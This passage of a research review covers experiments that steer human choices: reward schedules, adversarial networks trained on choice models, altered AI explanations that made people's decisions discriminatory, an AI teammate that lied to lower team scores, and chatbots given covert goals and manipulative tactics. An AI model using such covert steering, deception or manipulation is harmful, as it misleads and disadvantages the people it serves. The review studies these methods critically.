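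| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target pays | – | – | yes | – | – | yes | – | – | yes |
| Other option pays | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | yes |

Suppose someone has chosen the target on each of the first eight trials and predicts the next result from the last two. Trials 7 and 8 gave no reward. Both earlier times they had two misses in a row, the target gave a reward on the next trial, so they expect one on trial 9. A Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.2 would instead have lowered its estimate of the target's value from 0.30 to 0.19 after the two misses.

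A Q-learner is therefore most likely to leave the target after a run of misses, while someone using the contingent average is most likely to leave just after a reward, because a miss has always come next. A designer who trusts CATIE would give no reward for the other option on trials 4 and 7, when the person may try it. Trial 9 is a good place to use up one of that option's 25 rewards, because the person will probably be choosing the target and won't see it.

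People do show a pattern like this after rare rewards. Plonsky and Erev (2017), in *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect*, analysed many learning experiments in which a risky option occasionally gave a reward. On the trial after a reward, people were fairly likely to choose that option again. The probability fell to its lowest point on the trial after that, rose for about 15 trials, and then fell again. Plonsky and Erev attribute this wave to three habits: people search for patterns, they tend to change their choice after a surprise, and they avoid an option that has given bad results, so they may never find out that it has improved.

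### RaCaS, a schedule built on patterns

The highest score in the whole competition went to RaCaS ("Regularity as Carrot and Stick"), an algorithm with no fitted model of choice. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes it. According to *Behind RaCaS*, the team's own account, the idea came from informal tests of their static schedules, when colleagues who clicked through hundreds of trials kept saying they had worked out the logic. The team guessed that people enjoy being able to predict rewards, and designed a dynamic schedule that would give them something to predict.

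| Trials | The target pays on |
|---|---|
| 1–11 | every second click |
| 12–25 | every third click |
| 26–40 | every fourth click |
| 41–60 | every fifth click |
| 61–80 | every fourth click |
| 81–100 | every third click |

Someone who clicks the target four times at the start gets nothing, a cent, nothing, and another cent. If they try the other option on trial 5, they get nothing, and the target's reward pattern stops until they commit to the target again. From trial 12, the old pattern no longer works, but one more click reveals a new one. If someone goes ten clicks without a reward, the algorithm switches to an easier pattern to get them to choose the target again.

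The algorithm also has to place 25 rewards on the other option. It puts them on trials when the target also pays, so a person following the pattern takes the expected cent and misses the other one. It leaves any remaining rewards for the end of the session, when strongly steered people have mostly stopped checking the other option.

### The results

The organisers recruited 3,521 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave each of them one schedule. The competition's rules called for successive rejects, a method that assigns more participants to the schedules that are doing best so far.

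| Entry | Track | Basis | Choices for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaCaS, first version | Dynamic | Attraction to patterns | 70.4% |
| RaCaS, second version | Dynamic | Attraction to patterns | 69.2% |
| Static winner | Static | CATIE | about 65% |
| RaCaS team's best static entry | Static | Intuition | about 64% |

The two versions of RaCaS were nearly identical, so the second is close to a replication of the first. Together they averaged 69.8% across 262 people. The reported effect size implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval for the average is roughly 68% to 72%.

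The figure for the static winner comes from how far it trailed RaCaS. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues put the first version of RaCaS 3 to 8 percentage points ahead of the static winner and the second version 2 to 7 points ahead. Their test statistics imply that about 600 people faced the winning static schedule, so its average is probably accurate to within about a point.

Both teams' claims to have won can be true if the organisers' claim is about static schedules. But the static track gives only weak support for choice engineering over choice architecture. The RaCaS team's intuitive static schedule put the target option's rewards early and delayed or hid the other option's. *Behind RaCaS* reports that this schedule's score did not differ significantly from the winner's. Hebrew University's statement that CATIE significantly outperformed intuition could still be true of the intuitive entries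 as a group. On these figures, a good model did about as well as the best human intuition and clearly better than a less accurate model.

RaCaS could react to each person, so its lead over the static winner isn't a fair test of intuition against models either. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, an engineer with the right model gained six points by reacting, slightly more than RaCaS's lead. Reacting did not guarantee success, though, since RaCaS also beat every other dynamic entry.

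### What RaCaS cost people, and why it worked

RaCaS participants collected about 25 rewards on average, no more than they would have by choosing at random. People facing the other schedules averaged about 29. Among RaCaS participants, those who divided their choices fairly evenly earned 28, compared with 24.6 for the rest. The algorithm covertly steered people towards an objective they didn't know about and left them about four cents poorer, so it meets one definition of manipulation and caused a small outcome harm.

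Shani-Narkiss and colleagues conclude that people value regularity for its own sake, and that models based only on learning from rewards may be incomplete. The experiment can't establish this by itself, because someone with no interest in patterns would also have had a reason to prefer the target. RaCaS hid so many of the other option's rewards that a larger share of people's clicks on the target were rewarded. About three quarters of the rewards people found came from the target.

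A better test would compare RaCaS with a schedule that hides just as many rewards but rewards the target irregularly. The team acknowledges that it could not separate the appeal of predictability from a feeling of control, a dislike of risk, or the direct effect of reward. A model like CATIE might also predict much of the result, since a contingent average would pick up the target's pattern of misses followed by a reward.

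Whatever the explanation, the team had a rough idea of how people behave, informal pretests to adjust the timing, and a program that tracked each person's choices as they made them. The team did not need a model that could forecast the probability of each choice.

### Steering as a test of theories

Dan and Loewenstein argue that steering people's choices is also a new way to compare theories of choice. Researchers usually compare models by how much of the variation in recorded choices each one explains. They must also decide how heavily to penalise complicated models, and the recorded choices usually come from a narrow range of conditions. In a steering contest, researchers use each model to design a schedule, and the model whose schedule shifts people's choices the most wins, however complicated it is.

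Optimised schedules distinguish between models better than random ones do. On a random schedule, almost any sensible model will predict that the target gets about half of the choices, so overall shares barely separate one model from another. An optimised schedule depends on features specific to the model that produced it. If people don't share those features, the schedule will fail, as the CATIE schedules did on the simulated Q-learner.

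The contest tests the model, its fitted settings and the search for a schedule together. There are 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible schedules, so a team with an excellent model could easily lose because of a poor search. Using the same search method for every model would make the comparison fairer. A schedule can also succeed without a model, as the static entry that scored 64% did, so success is weaker evidence for a theory than failure is against it.

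### Did the best predictors steer best?

Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein present comparing models by how well they steer people as an alternative to comparing them by likelihood or explained variance. Both methods seem to rank the two models named in the results in the same order. CATIE steered people better than Q-learning did, and Plonsky and Erev had already found that CATIE outperformed the leading models on data from a 2010 prediction tournament.

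More general evidence also suggests that Q-learning's way of averaging rewards predicts people less well than some alternatives. *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption* (Erev, Cohen and Yakobi, 2022) compared two models on 246 people who chose repeatedly between three buttons. One model updated a weighted average, like a Q-learner. The other assumed that people recall a few past trials at random and choose the button that did best in them. The researchers fitted each model to a person's choices under some payoffs, then predicted the same person's choices under others. The sampling model's negative log-likelihood was 0.90 per choice, compared with 1.01 for the weighted average and 1.10 for guessing.

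The weighted-average model's main error was predicting that people would be 41 percentage points more likely to choose an option if it had just given the best payoff, when the increase was typically 16 points. Someone who relied on the model to design a schedule would expect a single well-timed reward to attract far more people than it does. These participants also saw what the other buttons would have paid, so the error may be a different size in the competition's task.

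Two models are too few to establish that better predictors steer better. The competition's deadline was also in late 2019, years before Centaur, though other researchers have since used the same task to train a neural network as an adversary. RaCaS is a clear exception to any strict rule linking prediction to steering, because it steered best without making forecasts that anyone could score.

### Two buttons and a few cents

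Participants received 40 cents for taking part and about 25 to 30 cents in rewards, so they had little reason to think hard about which button to press. They knew nothing about the options except what the designer let them experience. In everyday life, people can ask a friend, compare prices or leave, and a seller rarely controls every reward they receive. But a seller doesn't have to reward customers equally for choosing a competitor, and can offer more than a cent.

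Shani-Narkiss and colleagues think RaCaS might work less well outside the laboratory, but they regard 69.8% as a lower bound on what this kind of algorithm could achieve in the task, because they chose several of its settings arbitrarily. They contrast its effect (Cohen's d of 1.16) with the average effect of only 0.04 that a meta-analysis of nudges found after allowing for unpublished failures. This comparison exaggerates the difference because each RaCaS participant's score is an average over 100 choices, which removes much of the noise that makes a nudge's effect on a single decision look small.

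## Machines trained to steer a model of human choice

Entrants in the Choice Engineering Competition relied on either a formula for how people choose or intuition. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used machine learning instead in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They trained one network on records of people's choices to model how people choose, and a second network to steer the first by trial and error. They then tested the second network on people. This tests the argument that anyone who can predict people's choices well can use the predictive model to find inputs that will influence those choices.

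### Fit, train, test

The first stage is ordinary choice prediction. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted a recurrent neural network to records of people doing a task under normal conditions. The network processes a session one trial at a time and updates an internal state, a short list of numbers that summarises the session so far. It uses that state to estimate the probability that the person will choose each option next. The networks they used had between three and ten units, so they were far smaller than Centaur.

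In the second stage, they froze this network and used it as a simulated participant. They then trained another system, called the adversary, by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to favour those that earn it points. The adversary controlled the rewards or pictures that the simulated participant received, and earned points when the participant did what the researchers wanted. Training took hundreds of thousands of steps, far too many to run on people.

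In the third stage, people did the task in place of the first network, and the adversary controlled what they received. The network now followed each person's session and updated its internal state, which the adversary used to pick its next move.

In two of the three experiments, the adversary could react to the person in this way, which engineers call closed-loop control. In the other, a test of self-control, the control was open-loop, meaning the adversary received no information about the person's responses, only how far the session had gone and what it had already shown.

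Even the closed-loop adversary did no further learning during the test. It could respond when a person kept switching buttons, but any error in the network's predictions of what such people do next went uncorrected.

### Two buttons again

Dezfouli and colleagues took their first task from Dan and Loewenstein, including its budget of 25 rewards for each option. They first tried the method on simulated Q-learners. They trained the network on the choices of 1,000 Q-learners, without giving it the formula that produced those choices. An adversary trained on that network still got Q-learners to choose the target 73.4% of the time, slightly more than the 70% that Dan and Loewenstein had reached using the formula.

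For the human version, the network learned from the choices of 484 people, which Dan and Loewenstein had published. The researchers then recruited 157 other people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and these participants chose the target 70% of the time, compared with a baseline of 50%. The adversary had reached 76.4% against the network itself.

In simulations, the adversary typically opened with a run of rewards on the target and then made them less frequent. It used up the other option's rewards when the simulated participant was unlikely to choose that option and see them. RaCaS, the competition's top entry, hid rewards in the same way.

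RaCaS, which came from a good idea and some informal pretesting, had averaged 69.8% without a fitted model. The learned model had no visible advantage over it, though a small difference is possible because the two studies recruited people separately. The learned model is attractive because nobody needed to come up with the idea, and the same procedure could be applied to quite different tasks.

The adversary depended on having the right model. In simulations, the adversary trained for people got only 55.2% against the network that imitated Q-learners, and the adversary trained for Q-learners got 58.1% against the network that imitated people. Dezfouli and colleagues used held-out choices to pick the size of each network but do not report how well the networks predicted those choices, so we can't work out how much a given gain in accuracy would improve the steering.

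### How much of the effect survived in people

The adversary moved the network 26.4 percentage points above an even split and moved people 20 points, so about three quarters of the simulated effect survived:

(70 − 50) / (76.4 − 50) = 20 / 26.4 ≈ 76%

That share is fairly uncertain because it comes from 157 people. If their scores varied as much as those of the people who faced RaCaS, its 95% confidence interval is about 66% to 86%.

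Training against a model doesn't always weaken the effect this much. With Q-learners, the adversary scored 73.8% against the network and 73.4% against the Q-learners themselves, so it kept 98% of the effect. But Q-learners are easy to copy because they all follow one short formula, and these all had the same settings.

Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that some of the loss in people may have occurred because the 484 people who supplied the training data behaved differently from the 157 in the test. This is plausible because models transferred poorly between laboratory students and online workers in the gambling studies, though in this experiment the task and the rewards stayed the same.

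A second problem is that the network learned only from ordinary sessions. An effective adversary creates histories that rarely occur by chance, such as a long run of rewards on one side followed by none, so the network has to extrapolate. Training the adversary can make this worse because any search for the highest forecast favours the network's mistakes. For instance, the adversary might come to rely on an overestimate of how long people will stay with an option that has stopped giving rewards.

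The researchers kept their networks small partly to limit such errors. They also suggest retraining the network on people's responses to the adversary and repeating the process, which they conjecture would often converge on the intended behaviour. They didn't try this, so the 76% result comes from a single attempt.

### Timing alone

The second experiment tested response inhibition, the ability to hold back a habitual action. On each of 350 trials, people had to press the space bar if they saw a common shape and do nothing if they saw a rare one. The rare shape had to make up 10% of trials, but the adversary chose which ones. This was the open-loop version of the adversary, so it used the same policy for everybody.

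The network learned from 770 people who saw the rare shapes at random times and made 9.5 errors on average. The 139 people who faced the adversary's sequences averaged 11.7 errors, or 23% more. The researchers excluded anyone in either group who made 32 or more errors. If the adversary pushed some people over that limit, the true effect is larger than reported.

The adversary placed more of the rare shapes late in the session, when people were more likely to press by mistake. Saving them all for the end would probably have backfired, since people would have had to stay alert only briefly. About two extra errors in 350 trials is a small effect, but the adversary could control only when the rare shapes appeared.

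### A trustee that aims for profit, and one that aims for fairness

The third experiment used a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person receives 20 units of money and can send some to a trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the person sends, and the trustee returns any share of it, including nothing. The adversary played the trustee and could see how much the person had sent.

To train the network, the researchers recorded 232 people playing against a trustee that repaid at random. They then trained two adversaries on the same network, one to earn as much as possible and the other to make both players' total earnings equal. The first played against 209 people and the second against 155.

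The profit-seeking adversary earned significantly more than the random trustee. It started with high repayments, cut them sharply once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. The fair adversary left a significantly smaller gap between the two players' earnings than either of the other trustees did. Both adversaries did slightly worse with people than in simulation.

The adversary trained for fairness also had to steer people. If someone invests 10 units, the trustee receives 30, and returning 10 leaves both players with 20. But if the investment is below 5 units, the investor keeps more than the trustee receives, so no repayment can make them equal. With an investment of 4, for example, the investor keeps 16 and the trustee has at most 12. The fair adversary therefore made generous repayments in the early rounds to persuade cautious people to invest more. If manipulation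 means covertly steering people towards a hidden objective, the adversary was manipulating them, even though the result was fairer.

Others have since trained systems to influence people in ways that benefit them. Science News Explores' *AI learned how to influence humans by watching a video game* describes a system that learned from people playing the cooking game Overcooked how to nudge its human teammates towards better decisions. Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, reports an experiment with more than 1,000 people in which reinforcement learning adapted an AI's recommendations to each user and made decisions more accurate.

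### Predicting who can be steered

*Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) returned to the two-option and response-inhibition tasks with networks of only four units, small enough to interpret. It examined where such a network settles when it receives the same event over and over, such as choosing the first button and getting no reward. The network's preference between the buttons drifts for a while, then stops at a value called a fixed point.

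For that event, the fixed point was −0.24 in ordinary sessions and +1.11 in adversarial ones. On a log-odds scale, this is like the probability of choosing one of the buttons rising from 44% to 75%. George and colleagues found no significant change in the fixed points for rewarded choices. People under the adversary's influence may stop treating a missing reward as a reason to switch buttons, which would fit how the adversary made the target's rewards less frequent.

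They also report that a person's fixed point before steering predicts their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60. The 36% of people who were resistant started out nearly indifferent between the options. If this holds up, a company could tell from ordinary usage data which customers would be easiest to steer.

The correlation of −0.60 between starting value and susceptibility could be largely arithmetic. The slope of the relationship, −0.86 log-odds units per unit, suggests that susceptibility here means how far the fixed point moved. If so, anyone who starts unusually low will tend to show a large rise, whatever the adversary does. Even if the starting and final values were unrelated and equally spread out, the movement would correlate at −0.71 with the starting value.

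The study's two published abstracts mention no new participants. In the two experiments by Dezfouli and colleagues that used these tasks, different people took part in the ordinary sessions and the sessions with the adversary, so the data don't show how any one person chose in both. A proper test would record people's ordinary choices, predict who will be easiest to steer, and then try to steer the same people.

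George and colleagues propose using the fixed points to audit companies. An auditor would fit a small network to each user's behaviour log, find the fixed point for unrewarded choices, and flag users whose fixed point had drifted outside the normal range. This has the advantage of not requiring access to the company's algorithm. However, a user's habits can also drift because a product has improved or a rival has got worse, and the abstracts give no false-alarm rate. The logs would also have to record both what each user did and what they received. An auditor with that information could check more directly whether the timing of rewards depended on users' behaviour.

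### Explanations altered to change decisions

Outside the laboratory, many AI systems give advice, which may come with an explanation, such as a chart of how much a defendant's age and criminal record contributed to a prediction that they would reoffend. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), Li and Yin tested whether a learned model of users could help them alter such explanations to change people's decisions.

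They first recorded the decisions of 272 people, who each worked with an AI's help on one of four tasks: judging whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased, or whether it was toxic. For each task, a small network learned to predict the person's decision from the case, the AI's recommendation and the explanation. The networks correctly predicted between 65% (biased text) and 79% (reoffending) of held-out decisions.

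Li and Yin then used each network to search for explanations that would make a chosen decision more likely. They did not change the AI's recommendation, and they required the new explanation to support it. In the harmful version, the chosen decisions were discriminatory. In the income task, for instance, the explanations were meant to lead people to judge that men were high earners and women were not.

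The researchers showed these explanations to 310 new people and standard explanations to 603 others. They measured unfairness as the gap between two groups' false positive rates and, separately, the gap between their false negative rates. The altered explanations made decisions significantly less fair on one measure in three of the four tasks, and the fourth result was borderline. One of those three tasks had the least accurate network, so predicting 65% of decisions correctly was enough to have some effect.

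People mostly didn't notice anything odd, and they rated the altered explanations about as transparent and useful as the standard ones. In the toxicity task, though, they trusted the AI less than people who saw one of the two standard kinds of explanation.

In a helpful version, Li and Yin searched for explanations that would lead people to the decision most likely to be correct, which they estimated by combining the AI's recommendation with people's independent judgements. Another 276 people saw these explanations, and their decisions were significantly more accurate than with standard explanations in every task except toxicity, where people were already right more than 80% of the time. But even these explanations were misleading, because the researchers generated them without access to the AI model whose reasoning they were supposed to describe.

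The study doesn't establish that the predictive network was necessary, because no participants saw explanations slanted by hand. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) didn't use a learned model of users. They had a language model write persuasive explanations for wrong answers in various styles, and 205 participants reported trusting these nearly as much as sound explanations for right answers. The most convincing ones imitated an expert, with citations or statistics and a neutral tone. These participants rated their trust, whereas Li and Yin measured decisions, so the sizes of the two effects aren't comparable.

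### A teammate that lies

When people consult an adviser repeatedly, each piece of bad advice makes them less likely to take its advice again. In *Learning to Lie*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) built an AI teammate that took this into account.

Twenty-five teams of three students each played 25 rounds of a trivia game with the AI. In every round, the students answered a question, saw the AI's answer, discussed it, and divided points among themselves and the AI according to whom they trusted. The team scored only the points it had given to players with the right answer. In 10 rounds, the AI was right 75% of the time. In the other 15, without the students' knowledge, it chose between right and wrong answers to lower the team's score.

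To plan its lies, the AI needed a forecast of how trust would change. Musaffar and colleagues compared two. One was a formula from psychology, in which average trust before adjustment for the other players is

trust = (1 + s × right answers) / (2 + s × right answers + f × wrong answers)

Here s and f set how strongly people react to successes and failures. If both are 1, a player with seven right answers and three wrong ones has a trust of 8/12, or 0.67, and another wrong answer lowers it to 8/13, or 0.62. The other forecast came from a small neural network that used the players' average performance over the last five rounds.

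Scores fell significantly in the 13 teams that faced the network-based attacker (p < 0.01). They also fell in the 12 teams that faced the formula-based one, but not significantly (p = 0.12). The difference between the two attackers was significant (p < 0.05). As with CATIE and Q-learning, the model that steered people further also predicted them better. The network's predictions of how teams would divide their points had the lowest error, while the formula's were worse than assuming that everyone gets an equal share.

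The attackers differed in their goals and planning as well as their forecasts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of forecasting. The formula-based attacker planned to the end of the game and tried to maximise the harm compared with having no AI on the team, while the network-based one looked five rounds ahead and tried to minimise the score. The abstract of the 2026 version also says that the psychological model "does not lag too far behind" in predicting trust, so forecasting may explain only part of the difference in harm.

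The fall in scores doesn't show how much the planning added, because any teammate that becomes less accurate will probably lower the score until the others stop trusting it. A useful control would have been an AI that gave just as many wrong answers, but at random.

The students became suspicious. Under the network-based attack, they gave steadily fewer points to the AI's answers, though by then it had already made them lose points. They also learned the correct answer after every round, which people rarely do in real decisions. Without that feedback, a lying adviser could be harder to catch outside the laboratory, but the attacker would also lack the performance record it uses to plan. Musaffar and colleagues think their attack would be largely ineffective in the real world for this kind of reason.

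Having another AI allocate the points would not have solved the problem. The researchers gave several language models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, the record of right and wrong answers and the students' chat logs. The models divided the points about as well as the students did, and the attack significantly lowered the models' scores too.

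## Persuasion and manipulation in conversation

In the experiments so far, the steering system controlled a reward, a picture, an explanation or a quiz answer. A chatbot has far more options, because it can make any argument and change its approach after every reply. It may also have information about the person before the conversation starts, which should make it more persuasive if different arguments work on different people.

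### How much does knowing the person add?

The largest trials suggest that tailoring arguments to the individual adds little to their persuasiveness. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about political issues. Each person rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model that argued for one side, then rated the statement again. The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group.

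The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. They gave the model the person's first rating and written reasons for it, fine-tuned models on earlier conversations that included such details, and trained a system to choose replies to suit the person. The last two methods also used nine facts about the person, such as age and political party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), about a twentieth of the typical effect, and no method added more than one point.

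Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence had a larger effect, adding 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But many of the extra claims were false. With the fact-heavy instruction, 62% of the claims by a 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion, because telling another model to make things up produced more of them without making it more persuasive.

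One method in this study used a predictive model to choose a chatbot's replies. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a person would change their mind, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This increased persuasion by 2.32 points for two open models from Meta. The smaller one, with 8 billion weights, went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a much larger 2024 version of GPT-4o. The leading commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. For the open models, choosing replies this way also lowered the share of accurate claims by about two percentage points.

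### Why other trials found larger gains

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported clear benefits from tailoring in seven sub-studies with 1,788 people. In the first, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone adverts, such as one for an enthusiastic extravert and one for someone reserved and quiet. The researchers asked 120 people which advert in each pair was more effective, and gave them a personality questionnaire. Each additional standard deviation of extraversion went with a preference for the extravert's advert that was 0.40 standard deviations stronger. The figure was 0.29 in a repeat with 471 people, and telling them that an AI had tailored the adverts made no significant difference. Tailoring to agreeableness had no significant effect in either sub-study.

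These studies compared an advert that suited the person with one for the opposite personality. An extravert may like the introvert's advert less than an ordinary one, so the result doesn't show how much tailoring adds to a good general message. People were also judging the adverts, which doesn't show whether the adverts changed their minds. The same is true of *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, in which 1,244 people rated how persuasive they found political adverts that matched their personality more or less closely. In the experiments in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot's emotional language and personality changed people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on their donations.

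*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) measured changes of opinion in 900 people who debated for ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. GPT-4 with this information had 81.2% higher odds of increasing a participant's agreement with it than a human opponent without the information.

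That figure combines the effect of personal data with the effect of facing an AI. Without the data, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than a human's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data alone therefore raised GPT-4's odds by about 49% (1.812/1.219). The evidence for this increase is fairly weak (P = 0.04), since it comes from 150 debates in each condition, and human debaters gained nothing measurable from the same data.

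The researchers also told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it could not overwhelm people with facts. Such limits make a large difference. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI normally wrote 294 words per message and was more persuasive than champion debaters, who wrote 54. When they limited the AI to about 51 words and a human writing speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points, and it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Choosing the right argument may matter more when there is room for only one or two.

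*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. The model, the conversation design and the topic together explained 82% of the variation between studies, although there were few studies to analyse.

Another possible explanation is that the researchers used the wrong personal information. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) recommends using personality traits or moral values rather than demographics. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, found no gain from tailoring political messages to demographics, but they accept that other methods might work better. However, the models in the 2025 trials had people's own reasons for their opinions, which are much more specific than demographics, and still gained little. People volunteer their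 reasons and objections during a conversation anyway, so a chatbot without a profile, unlike an advert, may soon have much of the information a profile would have provided.

### Two trials from 2026

Personal information may help more when it bears directly on the decision. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three anonymous pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI, and rank them again. The AI always argued for a ranking assigned in advance. The researchers kept its evidence and line of argument constant and varied two kinds of personalisation separately.

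Matching the AI's style to the person's personality had no reliable effect on the rankings. Framing its arguments around the person's demographic details and values raised the share who reconsidered from 35.0% to 59.2% and doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking (odds ratio 2.04, 95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38). People noticed the personalisation and said they felt more influenced, but did not rate the AI as more correct or trustworthy.

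The researchers had assigned the rankings without regard to what suited each person, so the AI was using people's values to make an arbitrary recommendation seem right for them. It would presumably have used the same values to argue for a different one. This could look like ordinary good advice, because a person's circumstances are a good reason to prefer one investment over another.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested personalisation over a longer period, with chatbots designed to help rather than to promote a particular choice. Over five days, 992 people discussed relationships with one of three chatbots. One had the person's answers to a long survey, one remembered earlier sessions, and one had no personal information. Personalisation did not make people feel closer to the chatbot or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance.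 After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than those in the group without personalisation (Cohen's d of −0.35 and −0.41). The chatbot with a memory had no earlier sessions to draw on at that point, so its instructions to personalise may have put people off.

### Changing minds and changing actions

Most of these trials measured opinions, and what changes people's opinions may not change their actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, gave 14,779 people in Britain the chance to sign a real petition with their name and email address. A conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

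The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment. These correlations are weak evidence on their own, because with eight strategies only a correlation above about 0.7 would be statistically significant. The results for the fact-heavy strategy are more informative, because it was the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures, adding 16.2 points compared with 23.7 for a combination of all the strategies.

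Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. The small effect of personalisation on political opinions may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on actions.

### Google DeepMind's evaluation

Google DeepMind's evaluation of harmful manipulation, by Akbulut and colleagues, measured both beliefs and actions. It consists of nine studies, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). The 10,101 participants each faced one of three conditions:

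- Gemini 3 Pro with a covert goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
- Gemini 3 Pro with a covert goal and instructions not to invent information or deceive.
- No AI, but a set of information cards that favoured one side.

In the policy task, the goal was to make people support or oppose a proposal, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with direct payments. In the finance task, people divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the US, between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health task, they compared two invented supplements. For example, one sleeping tablet worked within 20 minutes but left 30% of users groggy the next morning, while the other was slower but had few side effects.

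People rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after. Those who started on the opposite side from the AI or the cards counted as having flipped if they crossed the midpoint of 50. Those who started on the same side, or exactly at 50, counted as having strengthened their belief if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. For example, someone who started at 60 and faced an AI arguing for a higher rating had to reach at least 80.

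Participants then received two offers. The free one let them sign a petition in the policy task, or ask to speak to an adviser in the other two. The other offer involved their bonus, and let them donate some of it to a civic organisation, stake an extra $1 on the investment plan they had chosen, or give up some of the bonus for a trial of their preferred supplement. Participants learned only afterwards that the organisations, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

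The table gives the share of people with each outcome, combining the three countries.

| Outcome | AI with manipulative instructions | AI with a covert goal only | Information cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: flipped belief | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: strengthened belief | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: flipped belief | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: strengthened belief | 49% | 42% | 17% |
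| Finance: staked the extra bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: flipped belief | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: strengthened belief | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The AI had its largest effects in finance. Akbulut and colleagues report that beliefs there strengthened in 49% of people with the AI and 17% with the cards. That is slightly less than a threefold difference, though the reported odds ratio of 4.76 could be misread as nearly fivefold. Part of the difference comes from the cards, which worked much less well in finance than in the other two subjects. The cards also argued for one side, so the comparison doesn't show how much the AI changed beliefs compared with no influence at all.

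Actions changed less than beliefs. Finance was the only subject in which the AI significantly increased commitments of money. In the policy task, it raised the share of participants who signed the petition from 34% to about 40%, but the difference in donations could have been due to chance. The AI had no significant effect on requests to speak to an adviser.

In health, the AI without manipulative instructions strengthened fewer people's beliefs than the cards did (50% compared with 58%), though the difference was only just significant. The health cards took the form of reviews by other users and were the most persuasive of the three sets. Participants also found the AI less knowledgeable and more repetitive in health than in the other subjects. The researchers suggest that its safety training on medical topics may have made it follow its instructions more rigidly. The AI's lower score in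 health may therefore be due to persuasive cards and a repetitive conversation, and it does not show that people are hard to influence about their health.

### Manipulative tactics and success

The researchers measured propensity by having a language model check every AI reply in the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false urgency and blaming an out-group. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when the AI was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a covert goal.

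The AI used these tactics more than three times as often with manipulative instructions, but none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two versions. Counting tactics would therefore have been a poor way to estimate how many people each version influenced.

The manipulative instructions significantly increased belief change in three of the six comparisons across the three subjects: the measure of strengthened beliefs in finance, and both belief measures in health. They made no significant difference to any of the six measures of action. The extra belief change may have come not from the eight tactics but from the order not to deceive, which only the other version had. The results don't settle this, because the researchers did not count tactics in the finance and health conversations.

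People were less likely to move towards the AI's position in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely when the AI maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests. If the AI appealed to fear when someone was already resisting, those appeals would look counterproductive even if they helped.

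The percentages also depend on the judge, which was 95% accurate on clear examples but matched human raters only 57% of the time on a set of difficult cases. When a language model played the participants in a further test, the share of replies with a tactic rose to 64.5% and 22.3%. The researchers think real and simulated participants behave differently in conversation. If so, testing a model only on simulated users could overstate how often it would try to manipulate real ones.

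### Differences between countries

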